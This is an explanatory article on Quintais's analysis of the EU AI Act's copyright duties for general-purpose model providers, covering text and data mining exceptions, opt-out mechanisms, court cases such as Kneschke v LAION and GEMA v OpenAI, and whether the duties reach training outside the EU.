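# Quintais on generative AI, copyright and the EU AI Act

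## What does the article argue, and which EU rules is it about?

*Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2025) is an article by João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. It is about the copyright duties in the AI Act, the regulation on artificial intelligence that the European Union adopted in 2024. These duties apply to companies that offer general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and image generators. Such companies train their models on enormous collections of text, pictures and music, much of it under copyright. EU copyright law already had rules on when they may copy that material without asking. Quintais examines how the new duties fit with the older rules and argues that the two do "not mix well".

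Quintais (2023) first wrote on the question in a post of the same title on the Kluwer Copyright Blog on 9 May 2023. He was working from a leaked European Parliament draft that would have required providers to publish a summary of their use of training data "protected under copyright law". He objected that nobody could comply if this meant listing works, because copyright arises without registration, the threshold for protection is low, ownership differs from country to country, and ownership records are poor. The final Act instead requires a summary of training content in general, whether or not it is protected. Quintais (2024) posted a preprint of the article on SSRN, a repository for papers in law and the social sciences, on 13 August 2024. The journal *Computer Law and Security Review* put the finished version online on 29 January 2025. The duties the article discusses began to apply six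 months later.

Quintais discloses in his footnotes that he took part as an independent expert in the talks on the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. He also discloses that he gave feedback on a template that the Open Future Foundation and Mozilla drafted for summaries of training data. The article calls this template "promising". These roles are relevant to his praise for the draft Code and the template, but they have little bearing on his reading of the statutes.

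Quintais makes four main claims. The duty to have a copyright policy is at most a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. Recital 106, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, cannot extend EU copyright law to training done abroad. A regulator's findings under the Act may still influence a copyright lawsuit, an effect he calls "regulatory spill-over". Finally, the present rules do too little to get authors paid, a problem he would address mainly through collective licensing and collective bargaining.

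### The copyright rules

A 2001 EU directive gives authors an exclusive right of reproduction, which lets them authorise or prohibit copying of their work by any means, in whole or in part, even if the copy is temporary. Training an AI model involves many such copies. A crawler saves web pages, engineers convert and store them, and the training run loads them again. The developer needs the rightholder's permission or a legal exception for each copy.

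Some scholars have tried to avoid this result by arguing that a machine copying a novel for analysis does not use it as expression, so copyright should not apply. Quintais thinks the AI Act has largely defeated that argument in Europe. The Act's Recital 105 treats mining protected material as needing authorisation unless an exception applies. Recitals are numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain an EU law but do not themselves create duties.

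The relevant exceptions, in the Copyright Directive (EU) 2019/790, permit copying for text and data mining (TDM). The directive defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 is open to anyone, and commercial developers will normally have to rely on it.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
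|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Lawful access to the work | Necessary | Necessary |
| Opt-out by the rightholder | No effect | Takes the work out of the exception |
| Contrary contract terms | No effect | Can override the exception |

An opt-out is a rightholder's express reservation of rights under Article 4(3). For online content, it must be made in a suitable form, such as by machine-readable means. Both articles cover only copying and extraction, so a developer who publishes a dataset of protected images, for example, cannot rely on them to defend the publication.

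The first German ruling on these exceptions that bears on AI shows how much depends on which of the two articles applies. A photographer named Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of image links and descriptions, for using one of his photographs. Commercial developers, including the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, have trained on LAION's datasets. On 27 September 2024 the Hamburg court decided for LAION. It classed LAION as a research body under the German version of Article 3, which applies even when a rightsholder has opted out.

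### Models, systems and the two duties

The AI Act adds copyright duties for model providers, the parties that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is the product a person uses, with an interface and other components around the model. Quintais compares the model to an engine and the system to the car. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. The distinction currently makes little difference for the largest companies, since they supply both.

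Article 53(1) contains the two duties:

- Under point (c), the copyright policy duty, a provider must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law and, in particular, to identify and respect opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology.
- Under point (d), a provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers, supplies the template.

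The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its other documentation requirements, but not from these two duties, which apply to models of any size. Smaller companies may comply in simpler ways. A company that fine-tunes another company's model is responsible only for its own modification.

The AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The scientific research exclusion ends when someone modifies the model and sells the result.

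Quintais pays more attention to the organisations that the Act's copyright duties do not cover. Common Crawl, which scrapes the web, and LAION, which prepares datasets, are not model providers when they do this work. They must follow the Copyright Directive, but they do not need a copyright policy or a training-content summary under the Act. An organisation can therefore do much of the copying on which commercial models depend and remain outside the Act's copyright provisions. A company that builds a product on a licensed model is probably outside them too. Quintais agrees with the German scholar Alexander Peukert that only the model provider has the access and control needed to comply. The gap is awkward because an infringing picture or song typically appears when somebody uses the finished system, and by then the model provider may be several steps up the supply chain.

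### Public duties and private rights

The article's central thesis is that the AI Act and copyright are different kinds of law, and this difference underlies these gaps. Like product-safety legislation, the Act sets conditions for putting something on the market, for the benefit of the public at large, and a public authority checks that they are met. Copyright is mostly private law. It gives a particular person a right against anyone who copies without permission, and that person decides whether to sue. Quintais borrows Peukert's description of the Act's copyright provisions as "a fusion of two different types of laws".

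A provider that publishes a uselessly vague summary of its training data breaches the Act, but it infringes nobody's copyright if it had lawful access to every source and respected every opt-out. If a dataset maker copies works from a pirate site, their authors can sue, but the AI Office has no case against it under Article 53. The Act's preamble supports keeping breaches of the Act separate from copyright infringement, since recital 108 states that the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright rules.

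Enforcement is divided in the same way. Only the Commission can enforce the model providers' duties, which it does through the AI Office. It can ask a provider to take corrective measures and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An author cannot sue for a breach of the Act; according to Quintais, a private party can at most lodge a complaint. To sue over copying, an author must go to a national court under ordinary copyright law.

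The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount applies to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million, so the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is relative to its turnover. A company with a turnover of EUR 100 million could be fined up to 15% of it, while one with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to 3%, or EUR 600 million. The Commission must take account of commitments the provider has made under a code of practice when it sets the fine, and none of the money goes to authors.

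The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, three weeks after the final Code of Practice appeared (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Under the Act's timetable as enacted, the power to fine model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Quintais is not alone in finding the arrangement odd. *Who Owns the Output* (2025), a study of how to attribute the output of language models, reports the criticism that the Act places private economic interests in a framework built for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That study also cites Quintais on the same provisions, so its support is not fully independent. But the text of the Act itself supports his thesis on who must comply, who enforces and where the money goes.

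### Is training text and data mining at all?

Everything so far assumes that training an AI model counts as TDM. If it does not, Article 4 does not protect commercial developers, rightsholders do not need to opt out, and developers need a licence or another exception for every protected work in the training set. When Quintais wrote, scholars disagreed about whether training counts as TDM.

In a 2024 article, Giuseppe Abbamonte concluded that all the copying involved in training and developing a model counts as text and data mining (TDM). The directive's definition supports this view because it covers "any" automated analytical technique. So does recital 105 of the AI Act, which describes TDM as a technique that developers use to build generative models.

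Eleonora Rosati replied that one cannot infer so much from the AI Act. Developing a model takes many steps, and some may fall outside the exception even if others fall within it. She pointed to copying that happens after the mining, such as the copies made when searching a dataset and retrieving items from it.

Tim Dornis rejected the premise, arguing that generative training is a different activity from TDM. Dornis and Stober (2025) also defend this position in *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*. They argue that mining extracts information about works, while a generative model also absorbs how the works express it, and that copyright exists to protect expression. Parts of their article rest on a study paid for by Initiative Urheberrecht, a German authors' rights organisation. They disclose this and state that the views are their own.

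Quintais's view is close to Abbamonte's. He considers it "mostly settled" that the definition covers training in a broad sense, and finds Dornis's position hard to reconcile with the legislation. But he leaves open the question Rosati raises, whether the definition covers every copyright-relevant act involved in producing a finished model.

Calling the question "mostly settled" was generous in January 2025. The Hamburg case concerned the making of a dataset, not the training of a model, and the EU Court of Justice had not ruled on the question. That July, a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) described an ongoing debate over whether the exceptions apply to generative training at all.

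The debate has since moved to the three-step test, which gives rightholders a second line of defence. Under this test, copyright exceptions may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. Martin Senftleben, another scholar in the field, has argued that the text and data mining (TDM) exceptions can cover generative training, provided that courts do not use the test as a "backdoor" for disapplying them. IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that, even before the test is applied, the exceptions' own terms do not cover every stage of copying involved in building a model.

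### Like Company v Google

The question then reached the Court of Justice in a case involving Like Company, a Hungarian business that runs web portals funded by advertising. On 21 July 2023, one of the portals published an article about a singer, Kozsó, who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot for a summary. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the chatbot's answer included the dimensions of a pool and public criticism of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

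Like Company sued Google in Budapest over the use of its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relied on the press publishers' right rather than copyright. This related right, in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, protects press publications against "online use" by internet services. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg, two about the chatbot's answers and two about training.

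Observers doubted early on that this case was suitable for deciding the law of AI training. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) called the link between the training issue and the facts "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society, a group of academics who publish joint opinions on pending cases, found the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious with it.

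Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the Court of Justice of the European Union but do not bind it, largely agreed with them. He considers both training questions hypothetical and thinks the Court should not answer them. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he gave two reasons. First, there is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. Second, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the right that Like Company invoked would not apply to it anyway.

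The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), dated 3 November, also discusses training, for completeness. In Szpunar's view, the TDM exception in Article 4 generally permits the use of protected works to train a large language model. He bases this on the exception's wording, context and purpose, and finds that the three-step test does not require a different reading. This directly answers critics who had hoped to use that test to stop generative training.

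KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) summarises the permission's two limits. A developer needs lawful access, which rules out circumventing technical protection and using plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. The developer must also respect opt-outs.

Szpunar distinguished the facts in a chatbot's answers, which anyone may repeat, from a publisher's way of telling them. A chatbot can infringe the publisher's right if it gets round a paywall or a block on scraping. It can also infringe if its answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. According to Rijo, the dolphin summary does not appear to meet that test.

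The opinion supports Quintais's reading of the exception on the point where Dornis disagrees most sharply. But Szpunar warns that his views on the hypothetical questions are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. If the judges follow his main advice, they will not rule on training, and the scholarly dispute will continue. The case was still before the Court on 16 November 2026, according to Schrepel (2026) in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*.

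### GEMA v OpenAI

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court limited the scope of the exception in a case that GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and songwriters, brought against OpenAI. The court held that song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce were infringing copies.

According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the court accepted that the TDM exceptions can apply to the development of a model and excluded only memorisation. Some commentators instead took the ruling as proof that the exceptions do not allow AI training. Quintais had commented on Open Future's summary template, so the two are connected, but other reporting on the litigation supports a similar reading. Conventus Law describes a ruling on a claim by GEMA in which the court applied the German version of Article 4 to generative training. The exception covered copies needed for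 analysis, such as format conversions and back-ups made while assembling the training material, but not reproductions inside the model.

That is close to Rosati's position that the answer depends on which copy is in question. In 2025, Quintais listed memorisation among the open questions and did not decide whether a model that can recite a text contains a copy of it. If the Munich court is right that it does, a provider could respect every opt-out, train only on lawfully accessed material, and still infringe because of what remains in the model.

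*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post for the IPKat blog, disputes this. It argues that collecting lawfully accessible data and copying it during development both fit the directive's definition of TDM. It treats memorisation as an unintended error that the law might excuse under a separate exception for incidental inclusion. However, the word "incidental" is harder to apply to the lyrics of a well-known song that a model can reproduce on request than to a stray line of text.

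## What must model providers do when authors opt out?

Under the Copyright Directive, a company already needs a licence to train a commercial model on a work whose rightholder has opted out. The AI Act also requires model providers to have a copyright policy. How much this adds depends on whether providers only have to write the policy or must also make it work.

### The strength of the duty

Quintais distinguishes three possible duties. Under a duty to achieve compliance, a provider would breach the AI Act whenever it broke copyright law, even by missing a single opt-out. Under a duty to make reasonable efforts, a provider whose crawler missed an opt-out despite well-designed checks would not breach the Act, although the author could still sue over the copying. Under a bare duty to have a policy, a provider would comply by writing one, even if it then ignored it.

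Quintais concludes that the duty is at most one of effort and may be purely formal. He finds the formal reading unsatisfactory and partly at odds with recital 106, which mentions compliance with opt-outs. The wording of Article 53(1)(c) is a stronger reason to reject that reading. It requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", which they would not need if they only had to write a document. A duty of effort fits these words best. The final Code of Practice also supports this interpretation, since its signatories promise to implement their copyright policy as well as draw it up, but a voluntary code cannot settle what the Act requires.

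The duty refers to EU copyright law in general, so in theory it could extend beyond training to a model's outputs. Quintais thinks this is possible but cannot see how it would work when another company runs the system that produces the outputs. He also thinks that tools developed for opt-outs could later serve as output filters, much as YouTube's Content ID became a general tool for policing uploads. He mentions freedom of expression as a concern, since a filter that blocks every close match would also block lawful quotation and parody.

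The Code has since committed its signatories to adopting technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content, and to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms. This does not prove that Article 53 requires filtering, because a company can promise more than the law demands.

### What counts as an opt-out?

Under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, rightholders must reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. The words "such as" make machine-readable means an example, but Recital 18 is stricter. For online content, it accepts only machine-readable means, "including metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a ...". For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration may be enough.

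The most common machine-readable way to opt out is robots.txt, a text file that lists which pages each named crawler may fetch. A site can use it to refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and allow all others. The TDM Reservation Protocol, designed for Article 4(3), puts the opt-out in a separate file, in the page's code or in the header that a server sends with each page.

National laws differ on the form an opt-out must take. Lawenda (2026) compares five of them in *Who sets the consent signal?* In Germany, an opt-out for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. Poland also requires metadata, while the Slovak provision does not require any particular form. Courts have also reached different results on robots.txt files. In a case about a news monitoring service, the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. The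 Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

Quintais also asks whether an opt-out attaches to the work or to each digital copy, and leaves the question open. Suppose a photographer blocks AI crawlers on her own website, but a newspaper that has licensed the picture does not block them on its site. If the opt-out attaches to the work, a developer may not copy the picture from either site, but if it attaches to the copy, the newspaper's version remains available for training. In practice, robots.txt works more like an opt-out for each copy, because it controls access to addresses on one site and cannot identify the same picture elsewhere.

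He also asks whether copyright owners must opt out before a crawler visits or can do so at any time until training ends. Since the copies made in training need a separate legal basis, there is a case for making developers check again before they train. But a developer that works from a stored archive may have no further contact with the websites in it, so it would have to revisit them all to find out which owners had since opted out.

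### Kneschke v LAION

The Hamburg case has become the main test of what "machine-readable" means. In 2021 LAION downloaded a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke from a picture agency's website. According to a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency's terms and the site's source code contained a plain-language ban on downloading by "automated programs".

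LAION's software checked whether the picture matched its description, then recorded the description and the web address in a dataset called LAION-5B. The dataset contains nearly six billion such pairs and no photographs, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's complaint is therefore about the download, and it does not matter for the case whether anyone later trained a model on the dataset.

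In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court decided for LAION under the research exception, so it did not need to assess the opt-out. It still remarked that a plain-language opt-out in a website's terms could be enough.

Quintais objects that this contradicts recital 18. In his view, website terms count as an opt-out only if they are machine-readable, which requires a suitable format, metadata, clarity and information about the rights. He adds that the AI Act aims at technical standards for opt-outs, which will clearly require more than a sentence in the terms.

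The recital is less clear than his objection suggests. It lists website terms among the machine-readable means, and these are almost always written in ordinary prose. Language models can read prose, so a company that builds them can't easily argue that its software cannot. But a crawler visits enormous numbers of pages. It can check a standard code with almost no computation, whereas interpreting legal prose on every site would be slow and prone to error. His reading is more workable, even if the text does not require it.

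On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed Kneschke's appeal, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). The court relied on both the general exception and the research exception, so this time the form of the opt-out mattered. The law firm CMS reports in *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* that the agency's clause did not meet the German requirements.

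The court's reasoning was narrower than Quintais's. heise online's *AI Training* quotes the judges as saying that a program able to compare pictures with descriptions could not necessarily evaluate long terms of use. They were apparently thinking of the technology of 2021, when LAION made its copy. A court judging a 2026 crawl could accept the same clause without contradicting them. Lawenda notes that the judges called the question disputed and said the requirement was not tied to any particular technology. If machine-readability depends on what machines can read at the time, plain-language opt-outs will become easier to defend as the technology improves.

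The judges also treated the agency's clause as an opt-out on Kneschke's behalf, because the agency was his licensee. This matters for the many authors who publish on websites they do not control.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and needed a justification. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one description is not TDM, since TDM means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of TDM, because the comparison produces information about whether the picture and text match. Koch explained that the court must refer any open question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which could delay a final ruling for a long time. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives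 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the judges decide the case under the research exception alone, they won't need to define "machine-readable".

### Declarations by collecting societies

Several collecting societies have announced opt-outs for their whole repertoire, including SACEM in France, Sabam in Belgium, and Pictoright and BumaStemra in the Netherlands. Sony Music made a similar declaration. Based on his reading of recital 18, Quintais thinks most of these announcements are not "appropriate" in the legal sense, though they may be useful as political signals. A crawler that fetches a song lyric from a fan site finds no mention there of the statement on a society's news page, and the statement itself does not identify which works the society represents.

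GEMA, the German collecting society that sued OpenAI in Munich, changed its contract with its members in May 2022 so that it could opt out for them, according to the judgment published by Gesetze-Bayern (2025). It published a declaration on its own website, and its 2023 tariff for online music also requires licensees to declare an opt-out. This requirement answers much of Quintais's objection, provided that licensees use a machine-readable form, because it puts the opt-out on the sites where the lyrics appear. It does not cover sites that publish the lyrics without a licence.

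### From web page to model

Even a valid opt-out can get lost between the different organisations that do the crawling, sorting and training. According to Quintais, for online content Article 4(3) seems to be aimed at people who run websites and those who scrape them, and it was not written with model providers in mind. However, technical solutions developed under the AI Act will not bind crawlers and dataset makers that are not model providers.

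| Stage | Typical organisation | Opt-outs under the Copyright Directive | Copyright policy duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Common Crawl | Binding, unless the research exception applies | No |
| Building a dataset | LAION | Not binding if it qualifies as a research organisation | No |
| Commercial training | Model provider | Binding | Yes |

The table assumes that EU copyright law applies to the copying, which is a separate problem when it happens abroad.

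If a site's robots.txt blocks GPTBot but has no rule against CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot can save the site's pages and still comply with robots.txt. This is common. Among sites that opt out by blocking particular crawlers, Lawenda found that the share blocking CCBot ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland across five countries.

A dataset maker then extracts the essay from Common Crawl's archive. The opt-out was in a separate file, robots.txt, so it is easily lost unless someone records it with the text. For the photograph, the dataset maker may keep only the link and the description, as LAION did.

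A model provider that obtains the dataset still has to download the photograph from the original site, where its crawler can read the current robots.txt. The essay is already in the dataset, so the provider can train on it without visiting the site or seeing the opt-out. Quintais finds it difficult to see how providers could ensure effective opt-outs for material that others have lawfully scraped.

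The essay's author is unlikely to discover any of this. Kochetkov (2026) points out in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that rightholders cannot independently inspect a training corpus to see whether developers respected their opt-outs.

### The Code and the search for a standard

When Quintais wrote, rightholders could choose among many opt-out tools, including those of the start-up Spawning AI, Google's control for its AI products, and Cloudflare's crawler blocker. He expected the AI Act to push towards a common approach, possibly linked to a public registry. The preferred way to comply with the Act is to follow a European harmonised standard, which gives a provider a presumption of compliance. Until a standard exists, providers can rely on a code of practice or ask the Commission to approve another method.

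The Code as published in July 2025 makes robots.txt the minimum. Signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow it, and to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that are technically workable and widely used by rightholders. The commitment includes crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf. It therefore covers some crawling that providers don't do themselves, but Common Crawl collects pages for general use, not on behalf of one company.

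Following the Code does not guarantee compliance with copyright law. Lawenda notes that the Code makes this explicit and that opt-outs in other appropriate forms remain effective. A signatory that obeys every robots.txt file can therefore still lose a copyright case against a rightholder who validly opted out by other means.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it made no commitments on copyright. The duty in Article 53 still applies to both companies, but they must show in another way that they meet it.

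In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation, which closed on 23 January 2026, on which opt-out protocols providers should have to recognise. According to Lawenda, by October 2026 the Commission had not published a list, and no harmonised standard defined an appropriate opt-out. The expected standardisation has therefore only partly happened. The Code gives robots.txt a privileged position, but there is no common standard and no sign of a registry taking its place.

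Robots.txt is an awkward basis for a copyright rule. Site owners have to know the name of every crawler they want to refuse, and many refuse the crawlers of AI search engines and assistants along with those that collect training data. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which adds a line to robots.txt stating what the content may be used for. A site can then permit search and refuse training without naming individual crawlers. But the site owner still makes one choice for everything on the site, and Paul Keller observed in a January 2026 policy brief for Open Future that site owners are often not the rightholders of the content they publish. A registry of works would avoid that problem, but it would need reliable ownership records, and Quintais describes the existing ones as poor.

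### Who actually opts out?

Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center who had no outside funding for the study, measured how website owners use these signals. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn mainly from Common Crawl, reached 3,445,751 sites, and collected each site's robots.txt, home page and other files that could contain an opt-out. Lawenda then compared the files with website platforms' templates to work out whether the owner or a company had written the signal.

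Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, Content Signals and directives to named crawlers were the main mechanism for more than 93% of opt-outs. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which was designed for opting out, accounted for at most 1.73%.

Based on these figures, counting opt-outs that appear only in a site's terms, the kind at issue in the Hamburg dispute, would raise the number of sites opting out in Germany by about 5%. The study counts sites rather than works, and a single picture agency may host millions of photographs, so the effect on the number of works could be much larger.

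Much of the difference between countries comes from one company's settings. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, permits search and refuses AI training by default, and archived pages suggest that it introduced the setting between August and September 2026. Its template produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Across the platforms studied, default opt-outs appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners must switch on appeared on at most 2.1%.

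The study also shows that the choice of data can easily distort the result. Sites that refuse CCBot rarely enter Common Crawl, so lists based on it leave out many of the owners most opposed to training. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak national registry. Of the sites reached, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Slovak list. Popular sites opt out far more often than others. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, the rate was 31.3%.

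The study doesn't measure whether crawlers obey opt-outs. It also misses blocks that companies such as Cloudflare apply within their networks, because these leave no trace in a site's files. The method adds some uncertainty too, because a language model supplied the labels used to check the classification, and the researchers formed their hypotheses after a first look at the data.

The findings raise a legal question that Quintais did not, which is whether a platform's default setting counts as a valid opt-out. Article 4(3) requires that rightholders themselves have expressly reserved their rights. A shop owner who has never opened Shoptet's settings has made no such decision, and may not own the copyright in the product photographs on the site. The Hamburg appeal court's treatment of the picture agency suggests that a platform might be able to opt out for its customers under a contract.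 But the agency held a licence from the photographer, and a company that only supplies shop software normally does not. Defaults account for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs in the five countries, so a developer that ignored them as invalid would be taking a considerable legal risk, and a court that agreed with the developer would invalidate most of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists.

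## Do the duties cover models trained outside the EU?

An opt-out has legal force only where EU copyright law applies to the copying. Many of the companies that sell models in Europe are American, and they can copy and train in whichever country has the most convenient law. When Quintais wrote, US courts were hearing more than 30 cases on whether fair use, a flexible defence to infringement, covers AI training. Japan's exception for "non-enjoyment" uses, in which nobody reads or views the work for its own sake, appears to leave plenty of room for training. Israel's Ministry of Justice has issued an opinion that machine learning on protected works is generally lawful.

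Recital 106 of the AI Act applies the copyright policy duty to every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the copying took place. Its stated aim is a "level playing field", with no provider gaining an advantage "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union". A company that trained a model in Tokyo, lawfully under Japanese law, would have to respect European opt-outs to sell the model in Europe. Quintais doubts that the recital can create this level playing field.

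### The objection from territoriality

The argument assumes that the policy duty requires more than writing a document, since a company can write a policy wherever it trains. It then runs as follows:

1. A recital cannot create a duty. The Court of Justice said so in rulings of 2005 and 2009. The binding text is Article 53(1)(c), which does not mention training abroad.
2. Copyright is territorial. An author has a separate right in each country, and each right covers only acts done in that country. A court must therefore establish where the copying happened.
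3. Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, the EU law on which country's rules govern non-contractual claims, points to the law of the country for which the author claims protection.
4. If a company makes all its training copies in the United States, EU copyright law does not apply to them. The company does not need the TDM exception, so an opt-out from that exception makes no difference.
5. Selling the finished model in the EU is a separate act. The TDM rules concern copying and extraction, and neither happens when a trained model goes on sale. The AI Act also distinguishes training a model from placing it on the market.

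Quintais sums up the third and fourth steps by saying that the law of the place of copying applies, but Article 8 applies the law of the country for which protection is claimed. If a photographer claims protection for Germany against a company that copied her picture in Texas, German law governs the claim. She will lose, because nothing happened in Germany that her German right covers. The result is the same as under Quintais's summary, but it depends on where the court locates the copying. A court that located it in Germany could reach the opposite result under the same regulation.

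He still held this position in June 2025, saying of the recital, "That's simply not how copyright law works" (MLex, *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, 2025). In a policy brief that month for the Lisbon Council, a think tank, he asked whether a company that had fully complied with a foreign country's copyright law could release its model in the EU (*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, 2025). He called the uncertainty a concrete problem for developing and adopting AI in Europe.

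According to a footnote, the Lisbon Council received support for the project from Meta and Google, and Quintais worked in academic independence. Both companies would benefit if European opt-outs did not apply to training abroad. But Quintais had already made the argument in the January article, so the support for the brief does not explain how he came to it.

### The arguments for a wider reach

Abbamonte describes respect for EU copyright as a "market entry requirement". The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere, and on this view they must respect opt-outs to enter that market. Quintais replies that the recital goes further than this general rule, because it extends the territorial scope of the policy duty, and with it the scope of opt-outs, beyond anything in Article 53.

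Malte Stieper and Michael Denga go further in a 2024 paper, *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act*, arguing that the Act gives the EU copyright directives "direct effect" against private companies outside the Union. They rely on the need for a level playing field, the logic of product-safety law, and the economic argument that model providers can prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else.

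Stieper and Denga's claim about direct effect is hard to accept as it stands. A directive tells Member States what laws to pass, and normally it cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, even inside the EU. The AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly, so the argument works better if the duty comes from Article 53 alone. Stieper and Denga also concede that offering a foreign-trained model in a Member State does not connect the earlier copying to that country closely enough for copyright law. They therefore agree with Quintais about copyright but disagree about what the AI Act adds to it.

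Rosati, by contrast, argues from copyright law itself. She would treat copying as part of a larger process connected to the EU, and apply EU law to it, if the copying is functionally essential to training a model that people in the EU can then use. She draws on international and EU law, including Court of Justice rulings on where an infringement takes place. Quintais answers that TDM and making a model available are different acts under different rules, and that "no amount of functional interpretation" can merge them.

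Rosati's view would have much larger consequences than Abbamonte's. If she is right, authors could sue for infringement over copying done in Texas, whereas a market condition would be for the Commission to enforce. Since the largest models are available almost everywhere, any other country that took the same approach could also apply its copyright law to nearly all the training in the world, and developers would have to follow whichever law was strictest.

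Peukert looks for a middle course between what he calls the "minimalist" solution, which is essentially Quintais's, and the "maximalist" solution, which ignores territoriality. He would apply the policy duty if the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU, though he sees problems with this test. Quintais considers the compromise unnecessary. He thinks ordinary territoriality already produces that result, because EU copyright law applies to any TDM step with a clear connection to EU territory, "most notably web scraping".

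### Three ways to train a model

Three hypothetical American companies sell their models in Europe. The first runs its crawlers in the United States, collects pages hosted there and trains there. The second runs crawlers in Ireland, collects pages hosted in the EU and sends the copies to the United States for training. The third does no scraping and trains in the United States on a dataset that somebody else compiled.

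The table applies each position to these companies. Not all the scholars discussed these exact situations, so some answers are inferences from their general arguments.

| Must the company respect EU opt-outs? | Scrapes and trains in the US | Scrapes in the EU, trains in the US | Trains in the US on another party's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quintais | No | Yes, when it scrapes | No, unless it also copies in the EU |
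| Abbamonte | Yes, as a condition of sale | Yes | Yes, as a condition of sale |
| Stieper and Denga | Yes, through the AI Act | Yes | Yes, through the AI Act |
| Rosati | Yes, under copyright law | Yes | Probably |
| Peukert | No | Yes | No, because it scraped nothing |

The disagreement matters most for a company that copies works and trains its model entirely in the United States. Suppose a Belgian illustrator's drawings appear on an American portfolio site with a machine-readable opt-out. Quintais and Peukert argue that only American law determines whether the company may copy them. The others would require the company to respect the opt-out, at least if it wants to sell the model in Europe.

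All the scholars would apply EU law to the scraping in Ireland, but on Quintais's reasoning that law would stop applying once the copies had left the EU. If a newspaper opts out after the crawl but before the training run, the copy made in Ireland was lawful, and the copies made during training are outside EU law. Quintais leaves open how late a rightholder may opt out when training takes place in Europe, but on his reasoning the answer would hardly matter for a company that trains in America. The company could also avoid EU law altogether by moving its crawlers, which may only require renting servers outside the EU.

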